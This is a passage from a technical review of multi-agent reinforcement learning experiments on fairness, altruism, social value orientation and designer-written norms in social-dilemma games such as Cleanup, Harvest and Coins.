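| 3 | 373 | 820 |
| 5 | 248 | 964 |
| 7 | 313 | 345 |

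The benefit is clear with three and five agents but has almost disappeared with seven. In Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, and selfish ones averaged 211. A total that low requires at least 38 hits with the fining beam per episode. Results varied greatly between the eight runs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical group, but it does show that envy can greatly lower the total when agents can fine one another.

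Guilt caused a different problem, because a strong guilt penalty made agents in Cleanup stop eating. The researchers' tuning procedure therefore led to a weak penalty, with β = 0.03 for groups of three and seven. With the fading and discounting used in the trace above, eating an apple that nobody else matches becomes a net loss at a β of about 0.035, so agents would be expected to stop eating at roughly that value.

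Mohamed and colleagues suspect the running totals mislead the agents. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks far behind, even though apples are about to grow for it. They built a version that adds an estimate of each agent's future reward and infers co-players' rewards from their behavior instead of reading them directly. Five such agents earned 1,353 in Cleanup and shared the cleaning almost equally. The poorest agent earned 252, compared with 96 under the original method.

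The improvement depended on agents seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 area, as in the 2018 experiments, the new version earned nothing. Adding the same estimate of future reward to agents that could read one another's true rewards also reduced their earnings from 573 to nothing.

### Adding altruism to fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also replace past rewards with future ones, and they combine a concern for equality with a concern for the other agent's reward. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries a 2022 conference heading, so its comparisons are older than the posting date suggests. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

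$$u_i = \left(s\,R_i^{\,\rho} + (1-s)\,R_j^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the agents' returns, meaning their discounted rewards from the current step onward. The weight $s$ is the agent's selfishness, from 0 to 1. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, sets its concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is a plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, the poorer agent's return matters more, until at very negative values nothing else counts.

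In Cleanup the researchers used $s$ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If two agents divide 10 points, an equal split is worth 5 to each, and keeping everything is worth only 0.02. An agent's reward is highest when it keeps about 2.6 and the other gets 7.4. Two such agents balance each other because each prefers the other to have more, but a selfish partner would have no reason to be generous in return. Wei and colleagues trained only groups of identical agents, and they note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders.

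They compared these agents with selfish agents, agents that each receive the group's average reward, and inequity-averse agents of the 2018 kind. Each group had two members. In the Cleanup version shown here, the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Agents | Cleanup: group reward per episode | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: group reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 9 of 10 | 720 |
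| Group's average reward | 180 | 0 of 10 | 580 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 2 of 10 | 430 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0 of 10 | 490 |

The combined reward had a smaller advantage in the standard game, which uses the ordinary cleaning beam. Both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs under the combined reward and in 3 of 10 under inequity aversion. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, and two agents have little opportunity for the kind of policing that made envy useful in a group of five.

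The Harvest results show that agents can strip an orchard while their rewards stay nearly equal, which a penalty on inequality cannot prevent. The selfish agents had the most equal rewards of any group, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 means perfectly equal.

Wei and colleagues then varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, making agents less selfish increased total cleaning. Strengthening their concern for equality left the total about the same but spread the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, altruism prevented overpicking, while changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. Even an extreme value of −10 only partly prevented the decline in the harvest.

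The rewards that Wang and colleagues evolved support the same conclusion for Cleanup, where it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Altruism can also divide the work very unevenly. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded five Cleanup agents for the others' earnings, the group collected 1,530 apples, more than with inequity aversion, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, very low selfishness also made both the rewards and the cleaning much less equal.

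## Simulations with agents that have a social value orientation

A designer can move an agent with an SVO from selfishness through equality to altruism by changing one number, the target angle. McKee and colleagues tested angles across this range in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches.

Earlier studies had mostly trained agents in fixed groups. Here each population had 30 agents, and the researchers drew five at random for every 1,000-step episode, so the agents' co-players kept changing. For each game they trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same angle, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the agents' angles from a bell curve with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

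The weight on missing the target angle was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. These weights gave the highest returns in trial populations of 20 altruists, and the researchers then used them for every target angle. Agents with other targets might have done better with different weights.

The table shows average extrinsic returns at the end of training. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

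| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
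| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives averages that fit the paper's median earnings. If so, five altruists in Cleanup earned about 94 per episode, and five agents from a mixed population with a mean of 75° earned about 323.

In HarvestPatch, homogeneous populations of altruists earned the most but divided their earnings very unequally. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean orientation of 75° earned more than three times as much as the altruists and shared their earnings much more evenly.

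### Equal but poor

Agents with a target angle of 45° did only slightly better than selfish agents in HarvestPatch, and both kinds earned negligible rewards in Cleanup. The angle does not measure how much the agents earn, so the SVO term gives them no incentive to change when their rewards are equally low.

It also gives no agent a reason to be the first to clean. An agent that goes to the river while the others eat falls behind them, and the penalty for being behind is as large as the penalty for being ahead.

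Guo and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave every agent in a group the same angle. The table shows group returns in four of their nine games. Their published settings list only one random seed, so small differences mean little.

| Game | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
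| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

The 45° target, which favors equal rewards, works almost perfectly in Coins, where two agents each have a color. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. The target is effective here because the harmful act itself immediately creates a gap of 3 between the agents' rewards. Overpicking in Harvest does not make rewards unequal if every agent does it.

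In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with an SVO has a reason to cooperate with a defector only if its target angle is above 67.5°. The larger games have no exact threshold but show a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues' Harvest and Clean Up groups improved greatly somewhere between 45° and 67.5°, and McKee and colleagues' mixed Cleanup populations earned a substantial amount only with a mean of 60° or more. Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when an agent gives them away, required full altruism.

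### When everyone is altruistic

When a team shares its reward, an agent can learn to do very little because it is also rewarded for its teammates' work, which is known as the lazy-agent problem. McKee and colleagues describe an unusual version of it in their uniform altruistic populations, where most agents stopped trying to earn reward for themselves and a few specialized in collecting apples. The agents that stopped earning may still have been working, since in Cleanup some agent has to clean the river.

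An altruist with a 90° target meets it when it earns nothing and the others earn something. In a group of five such altruists, they can't all meet the target at once. If they earn equal amounts, each misses by 45°. If one agent earns everything, it misses by 90° and the other four meet the target, so the average miss falls to 18°.

The penalty is also capped, because an agent's reward angle can't differ from its target by more than 90°. An agent that is already far ahead incurs almost no extra penalty for eating another apple. This may be how a few agents end up collecting apples even though they have the same altruistic target as the others.

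A plain shared reward can divide agents in much the same way. When Wei and colleagues gave two Cleanup agents the group's average reward, one cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. Equality was 0.06, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs. Shared-reward pairs cleaned almost as much as pairs given the combined altruism and fairness reward, but earned much less. One agent doing all the cleaning was less effective than two sharing it.

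Mohamed and colleagues tested a simpler SVO reward, which adds a weighted sum of the agent's own recent earnings and the others' average. With five agents in Clean Up, it raised the group's total from 248 to 1,405, but the poorest agent earned only 5, and the two lowest earners did 86 percent of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, it raised the total for seven agents from 211 to 744, but the poorest earned 3, compared with 28 in a selfish group.

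The researchers also tried leaving each agent's reward unchanged and using estimates of the others' outcomes only to decide which of that agent's actions to reinforce. In Clean Up, this lowered the total to 1,205 and raised the poorest agent's earnings to 84, although the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, these agents did no better than selfish ones.

### Does mixing orientations help?

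McKee and colleagues argue that diversity prevents this kind of specialization. Agents in a mixed population meet co-players with different orientations, so they should learn general policies that work in many kinds of group. McKee and colleagues support this with the median agent's earnings, which stay low when a few agents collect most of the apples. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the corresponding averages were 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

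The medians imply that the median altruist in HarvestPatch earned roughly 6 per episode, when the average was about 52, which confirms that the altruists shared rewards very unequally. But the tests do not isolate the effect of mixing, because they pool populations with different mean angles. The mixed populations did best at a mean of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. In Cleanup, mixed populations with means of 45° or less earned almost nothing, so nearly all of the advantage must come from the two highest means.

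The mixed and uniform populations have only one mean social value orientation in common, 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, but the mixed populations' earnings varied so much (a standard deviation of 236) that the difference could easily be due to chance. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing.

A 75° target could reduce specialization even if every agent had it. An altruist that earns as much as the others is 45° short of its 90° target and can reach it by giving up all its apples. With a 75° target, it would be 30° short, and giving up all its apples would put it 15° past the target. That shrinks the gap by 15° instead of 45°, so the SVO term gives the agent only a third as much incentive to stop eating altogether.

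Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that mixing is unnecessary for cooperation. Their uniform groups at 67.5° earned 1,060 in Clean Up, although the researchers don't report how evenly the agents shared it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded every agent for the others' apples at the same fixed rate. Clean Up groups earned 1,780 when another agent's apple counted half as much as the agent's own, and 970 when all apples counted equally. The researchers suggest that a fully shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. In Harvest: Open, however, groups did best when all apples counted equally.

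A better test of mixing compares populations that have the same mean angle but different spreads. In HarvestPatch, when the mean was high, populations with a wider spread of angles had slightly higher median earnings (p = 0.03). There was no clear effect in Cleanup. The range of spreads was narrow, so greater diversity might still help.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) estimated how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation. In HarvestPatch, populations with mixed social value orientations (SVOs) varied more than uniform ones, and uniform SVO populations varied no more than agents without an SVO. More variety does not necessarily raise earnings. When the researchers increased variety by training larger populations without SVOs,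 HarvestPatch agents earned no more in groups with agents from other populations.

Agents can also differ in whom they care about. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) rewarded agents for the earnings of selected neighbors in a network. The choice of neighbors affected how often agents fired the beam in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup.

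A high median means that most agents earned something alongside co-players from their own population. This is not enough to support the claim about general policies, which would also require tests with co-players from outside that population.

### Habits that nobody enforces

McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population per game, with target angles averaging 75° (standard deviation 7.5°). Over 100 episodes, agents with higher targets behaved more cooperatively. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. In Cleanup, an agent with a 10° higher target removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents still tended to act somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

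The researchers also describe two habits as conventions. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles kept farther away from the others, which helped because several agents in one patch can quickly destroy it. In Cleanup, such agents tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples, rather than wait until the orchard was empty. This effect was small. An agent with a target angle 10° higher had about 0.3 more apples in view when it switched to cleaning.

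Neither habit is clearly a norm. Agents could have fined a co-player for crowding a patch or cleaning too late, but the paper reports no such pattern of sanctions. There is also no evidence that the agents classified these acts as wrong. A newcomer that crowded a patch would get no signal of disapproval, and could learn to keep its distance only if crowding affected its own rewards.

The distance that agents kept from each other varied with their own SVOs, which suggests that they kept apart at least partly because of their individual preferences. Keeping apart might still be a convention in Lewis's sense, if an agent did it because its co-players did. For example, each agent could work its own patch, with patches assigned arbitrarily. A test would be to put an agent that keeps its distance among agents that crowd together. If it still kept away, it would not be following a convention.

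Cleaning early is a weaker candidate for a norm. A selfish agent would rather let the others clean, but a social value orientation changes that preference, so agents can keep up the habit without a shared rule.

Caring about others also doesn't determine whose turn it is to do something that lowers their own reward. Mohamed and colleagues studied this in Escape Room, where three of five agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever before the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Groups with an SVO reward averaged a total of 14.9 out of a possible 17. In the groups that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode.

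The researchers then gave altruistic and inequity-averse agents, though not SVO agents, a running record of who had earned most in earlier episodes, and reduced the reward of those who had been ahead. The agents began to share the work of pulling the lever, but the groups earned only about three quarters of the maximum. The number of agents pulling was consistent with each agent choosing independently, so often too few or too many pulled. Giving all the agents the same accurate record made little difference, because they still had no rule for deciding who should pull next.

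## Simulations in which agents have unequal rewards or abilities

In the fairness simulations so far, every agent in a group had the same abilities and earned the same amount per apple. An agent that got ahead had often taken too much or left the cleaning to others, so penalizing unequal rewards roughly meant penalizing defection. This no longer holds when agents differ. If one agent earns three times as much per apple as another, their rewards will be unequal even if both pick with the same restraint.

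In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues argue that inequity aversion and SVO depend on the hidden assumption that a difference in reward reflects a difference in cooperation. When this is false, agents can lose reward for cooperating, and those with lower rewards can reduce their penalty by defecting.

### Two prisoners with different sentences

The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. The second prisoner has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to her sentence in every outcome.

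| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner serves one year less by defecting, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both cooperate than if both defect. The second prisoner's best outcome (5 years) is worse than the first prisoner's worst (3 years), so she serves more time than he does even when she defects and he cooperates.

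Fehr and Schmidt's formula therefore gives her a reason to defect. She is 5 behind if both cooperate and only 2 behind if she defects on him, so defecting reduces her envy penalty by 3α and her gain from defecting rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first prisoner would increase his lead by 3 if he defected, so his gain from defecting falls from 1 to 1 − 3β. Both results hold whatever the other prisoner does. If β is above 1/3, he always cooperates and she always defects. Together they serve 8 years, instead of the 7 they would serve if both cooperated.

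Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each prisoner's payoff on a scale from that prisoner's own worst outcome (0) to their own best (1):

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i - r_i^{\min}}{r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}}$$

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

This step is called normalization. The gap is now 0 when the prisoners make the same choice and 1 when one exploits the other. Only the fairness penalty uses the normalized numbers, so the prisoners still care about their actual sentences. Defecting on a cooperator saves a year and creates a gap of 1, so each prisoner is willing to cooperate with a cooperator if β is at least 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so normalization produces the same kind of Stag Hunt that inequity aversion produces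 in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

The designer has to choose the weights again. If neither prisoner had an earlier conviction, a β of 1/3 would be enough without normalization, because exploitation would create a gap of 3 instead of 1.

### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues tested the problem in Coins with two agents and in a version of Harvest with ten. In one pair of experiments, half of the agents earned 1.5 per item and the other half earned 0.5. In Coins, an agent also lost twice the value of its own coin whenever the other agent took a coin of the first agent's color. In Harvest, agents could use a beam to remove each other for 25 steps.

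Selfish agents in Coins took coins of both colors and earned about zero on average. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular often failed to cooperate. Social value orientation helped only a little.

In Harvest, inequity aversion made the low-reward agents, who were half the group, stop moving. To earn as much as a high-reward agent, each would have had to pick three times as many apples, and the penalty for falling behind was large. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples, and their harvest lasted longer into the episode.

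Agents with an SVO target of 45° earned more than inequity-averse ones, but the low-reward agents seem to have aimed their beams at the high-reward agents. The low-reward and high-reward agents zapped about equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. This evidence is indirect, because high-reward agents might also have been hit more if they spent more time near the apples. A count of how often each agent zapped each of the others would have been more convincing.

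Envy still gives low-reward agents an incentive to stop high-reward agents from eating. A low-reward agent narrows its gap with a high-reward agent by 0.5 when it eats an apple, but keeps the gap from growing by 1.5 when it stops that agent from eating one. Unlike in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, an agent here can be ahead without overpicking, so envy can lead others to punish it even when it has done nothing wrong.

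Two other experiments kept the reward per item equal but gave agents different abilities. In Harvest, five of the ten agents had a wider zapping beam. Inequity aversion increased the group's returns and reduced the time agents spent out of play, but it widened the gap between these five agents and the others on both measures.

In Coins, whenever one agent took the other's coin, only coins of its own color appeared for the next 25 steps. Among selfish agents, this apparent advantage hurt that agent because the other took most of those coins. Inequity aversion and SVO both improved on selfish learning, but slowly.

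### Three repairs

The first fix is normalization. An agent's full range of possible rewards is unknown in a simulated world, so Demir and colleagues normalize using the lowest and highest values that the agent's time-smoothed reward has reached so far.

The second repair gives each agent its own weight on the fairness term. The researchers compare this to progressive taxation and argue that agents with more influence on the environment should meet a higher standard.

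The third repair replaces the global record of everyone's rewards with local estimates. Each agent reads the current normalized reward of any agent it can see, and for an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. In Harvest, where each agent sees only an 11-by-11 area, these estimates soon became fairly up to date.

With all three repairs, both inequity-averse agents in Coins collected only their own coins and learned to do so faster. The low-reward agents in Harvest took part again. Under SVO, high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of play than low-reward ones. The repaired rewards also made agents with wide and standard beams behave more alike.

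The researchers tested the repairs only together, but the set-ups partly indicate what each contributed. Agents in Coins can see the whole grid, so local estimates cannot explain the improvement there. In the wide-beam version of Harvest, both types of agent had similar reward ranges, so normalization had little difference to correct, although it still changed the overall size of the penalties.

The individual weights may simply offset the high-reward agent's larger gains rather than hold powerful agents to a higher standard. In Coins, the high-reward agent's weight was three times the low-reward agent's, matching the ratio of their rewards. With equal weights, a given gap after normalization would carry the same penalty for both agents, but the high-reward agent would still gain three times as much from each coin, so it needs three times the weight to be equally deterred. But in Harvest,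 where the ratio of rewards was the same, its weight was only 1.5 times as large. The researchers set these weights by hand and suggest that agents could learn them in future.

Local estimates reduce the information that agents need but do not make rewards private, because each agent still reads its neighbors' normalized rewards directly.

Normalization also has a weakness that these experiments did not test. An agent's past range reflects what it has earned, which may be much less than it could have earned. Suppose one agent has kept another out of the orchard, so the first agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 20 and the second's from 0 to 2. If their smoothed rewards are now 10 and 1, both normalize to 0.5 and the inequity penalty is zero. The formula gives the same result whether the second agent earns less because its apples are worth less or because its rival has been driving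 it away.

### Proportional fairness

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, look for a fair way to divide the costs of cooperation without penalizing gaps in reward. They object to simply maximizing a group's total because this can demand extreme sacrifices. By that standard, a healthy person might have to give a kidney to a stranger, who would gain more than the donor lost. The researchers add up the logarithms of the agents' expected rewards instead:

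$$U_i = \log V_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected long-run reward and $a$ is its altruism, from 0 to 1. Raising an agent's expected reward from 2 to 4 counts as much as raising it from 20 to 40, so a gain of the same size matters more for an agent that has little. When $a$ is 1, every agent tries to maximize the product of all the agents' expected rewards, a standard called proportional fairness.

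In a two-player social dilemma where exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

$$a \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

where $T$, $R$ and $S$ are, as before, the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation and being exploited. All payoffs must be positive. If we add 1 to every payoff in the original Prisoner's Dilemma to meet this condition, the threshold is about 0.29. If we add 10, it is about 0.55. Without logarithms it would be 0.67 in both cases.

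The logarithm also removes the effect of differences in reward scale between agents. Tripling all of an agent's rewards adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change any agent's best policy. Agents that earn 0.5 and 1.5 per apple would therefore have the same incentives as agents that both earn 1 per apple, without normalization or individual weights.

A fixed disadvantage, such as the second prisoner's extra five years, is harder to handle. We have to add a constant to both prisoners' payoffs to make them positive, and the constant we choose affects what they should do. If we add 10, two fully altruistic prisoners do best when both cooperate, but if we add 8.5, they do best when the first cooperates and the second defects.

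Xu and colleagues tested their method in Cleanup with seven agents that earned the same amount per apple. Each agent had its own neural network, and episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the apples had an advantage. With $a$ = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Agents that maximized the plain total collected about 40, and only two of the seven picked any. Their Gini coefficient was about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and a value close to 1 means one agent has nearly everything.

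Of the settings the researchers tried, the new method nevertheless performed worst with full altruism and best with $a$ = 0.7. Like Guo and colleagues, they suspect that a fully shared reward makes it hard for agents to learn from their own actions. The comparison with the plain total is therefore weaker, because they tested the plain total only under full altruism.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports a much smaller benefit. It compared fair objectives with the plain total, using learning algorithms in which agents update their policies one after another. In Cleanup, the fair objectives led to more equal outcomes but hardly increased the number of apples. The earlier threefold difference may therefore have depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Training also became unstable when the objective gave more weight to the worst-off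 agents than proportional fairness does, because the whole group's learning then depended on its weakest learners.

The follow-up also criticizes both the original and repaired forms of inequity aversion because their rewards depend on history. The same action in the same situation can earn a different intrinsic reward depending on what happened earlier, but the usual mathematical guarantees assume that rewards depend only on the current situation and actions. Designers could partly address this problem by including the running totals and past ranges in what agents observe.

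### Who owes what

Choosing a scale for comparing agents also involves judging what they owe each other. Normalization leaves the second prisoner's extra five years out of the comparison. That may be reasonable if she deserves them, but if a biased court imposed them, one could argue that the first prisoner should make more of the sacrifices that cooperation requires. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to decide whether to normalize.

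People often use norms to decide what is fair when group members are unequal. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, studied groups of three in which one member had 40 points and the others had 20. They asked students outside the groups what would be fair if one member did not contribute everything. In 36 percent of the answers, contributions were proportional to what each member had; in 26 percent, they equalized earnings; and in 12 percent, they were equal.

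When people played the game, groups that could not punish drifted toward contributing nothing. When punishment was possible, members of groups that fell short of full contributions came to give in proportion to their points. But when no one could contribute more than 20 points, the richer member gave no more than the others. Members enforced each of these norms by punishing those who gave too little.

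In *Human-centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people who started with unequal amounts of money voted on how to divide a shared fund. An AI system trained to win votes proposed a rule that paid people largely according to the share of their own money they had contributed. It won 66 percent of votes against equal division and 61 percent against paying people in proportion to the amount they contributed. Like normalization, this rule measures contributions relative to what people have. But under a simpler rule based only on the share contributed, the richest players did not increase their contributions over time, which left less for everyone.

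A group may not need to agree on what each member should contribute to cooperate. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, studied 192 people in groups where one member benefited more than the others from the shared fund. About a fifth thought everyone should contribute the full amount, a fifth favored equal earnings, and a fifth wanted something in between. Groups that disagreed contributed about as much as groups that agreed. All the groups could punish low contributors, so the result may not apply where punishment is impossible.

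Demir and colleagues' repaired agents cooperate without learning any norm. This gives the method an advantage over a norm-compliance reward, because it works even if the group has never agreed on how to treat unequal members.

Someone still has to judge who owes what, and here the designer does so by setting the range, the individual weights and the definition of cooperation. In Coins, cooperation means collecting only coins of one's own color. When the high-reward agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the pair gains 0.5, the same as if the owner had collected the coin. Since the pair's total reward is the same either way, counting the act as defection has to be justified by ownership or fairness.

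A designer who knows how the agents differ and is willing to make these choices can use the repaired rewards. These rewards are less suitable for an agent that will join groups with different ideas of a fair share, because its scale would not change from group to group. An agent that learned the scale from its group could adjust, though it might also learn an unjust scale.

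## Simulations with rules written by the designer

The simplest way to give agents a norm is to write it into the simulation. The designer decides which acts the group disapproves of, and the agents only have to learn to follow and enforce the rule. Researchers can then change the rule, keep everything else the same, and see the effect.

### A poison that acts late

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022; preprint January 2020) did this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using a world where agents eat berries. Every berry, including the poisonous pink ones, normally gives 4 points. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats a pink berry, and berries it eats from then on give only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it faces the same credit assignment problem as an agent that overpicks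 in Harvest.

Unlike Harvest, this world is not a social dilemma, because berries are plentiful and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. A fairness reward would help little, since agents that all eat the poison stay equal. The experiment therefore tests whether a norm helps agents learn, not whether it stops them from exploiting one another.

The researchers made the pink berry taboo. An agent that eats one changes color, a mark that the other agents can see but it can't. Any agent can fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. As with Vinitsky and colleagues' agent, only sanctioning earns the norm-compliance reward, but here a hard-coded marker shows who has broken the rule.

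With these numbers, firing gains points on average only if the target is at least 57 percent likely to be marked (20/35). A taboo berry gives 4 points and risks a loss of 35, so even without the poison, eating it loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11 percent. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points. The group recovers this loss only if the punishment stops agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned, at a loss of 3 points each.

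Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with both that taboo and one on a harmless berry. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode. Training lasted about a billion steps, with 15 populations for each of the two sets of taboos.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. After the initial learning, the group earned more reward than it would have without the rule, even counting the reward lost to punishments. Agents consistently stopped shooting unmarked agents first, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Punishments rose at first, then fell because fewer agents were breaking the rule.

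### A second taboo on a harmless berry

Groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training (about 300 to 600 million steps). The p-values were 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022, and the first two remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. The groups with both taboos earned more even though the second taboo makes agents give up a good food, and the group loses 20 points whenever one agent punishes another for eating it.

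Early in training, agents with two taboos broke taboos more often than agents with one, because there were twice as many forbidden berries. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one taboo and spent less time poisoned.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and following it. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent ate, so practice enforcing one taboo helps agents enforce the other. To comply, however, agents must learn to avoid each forbidden color separately. A second taboo produces more marked agents and so more practice at punishing them. Punishment then becomes quicker and more certain, which makes it easier for agents to learn which berries lead to it.

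The researchers checked this by comparing populations with the same rules. Those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, though the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

They also took agents out of training at various points and put each one in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Early skill at punishing was again associated with later avoidance of the poison, with correlations of −0.86 for one taboo and −0.46 for two (p = 0.085).

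The comparison between one taboo and two is a controlled experiment, so it is good evidence that the second taboo caused the gain. The evidence that it did so through practice is weaker because it is correlational. A more direct test would teach agents to hit marked targets before giving them any taboo. If practice explains the result, adding a harmless taboo should then help little.

The advantage was no longer significant in the last 40% of training, presumably because agents with one taboo had practised enough to catch up. By then the extra rule did little harm, since few agents broke it and other berries were plentiful. Where food is scarce, a ban on harmless food would do more harm, which might outweigh the benefit of faster learning.

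The experiment also does not show where enforcement comes from, because the researchers supplied both the list of taboos and a large reward for punishing offenders. They suggest that a group could sustain such a reward by punishing members who fail to punish, but they did not simulate this.

### Harmless rules as evidence of enforcement

Köster and colleagues call the second taboo a "silly rule," meaning a rule with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which defines it more broadly as a rule that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. By that definition the taboo on poison is also a silly rule, because the poison harms only the eater.

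Rules with no apparent practical purpose can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although ethnographers saw no practical reason for either. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village. A machine that copied only the useful steps of making an arrow would break the group's rules.

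In their formal model, silly rules have a benefit other than practice, because they show members whether the group enforces its rules at all. Members meet in pairs, and chance makes one a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is someone who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't, but if the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

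Members don't know what share of the group punishes, but they learn from each partner they meet. They can also leave for good, which gives a reward of 0. If punishing doesn't lower the punisher's reward, staying is worthwhile when more than half the members punish. Meetings about silly rules add information without reducing the number of important meetings.

For example, suppose a member starts out believing that 60 percent of members are punishers, but only as strongly as if she had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Meeting a single non-punisher lowers her estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 percent. Suppose she waits for five important meetings before deciding whether to stay. Without silly rules, she will have seen five partners by then. If nine meetings in ten are about silly rules, she will have seen about 50. The table shows how often she would make the wrong decision.

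| True share of punishers | Mistake | After 5 partners | After 50 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Leaves a group worth staying in | 32% | 6% |
| 40% | Stays in a group worth leaving | 32% | 10% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members with this same weak starting belief, in which punishing reduced a member's payoff only slightly. When 60 percent of members were punishers and nine meetings in ten were about silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 important meetings per member, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 percent were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed much sooner, which was better for their members because they had come to lose more than they gained by belonging.

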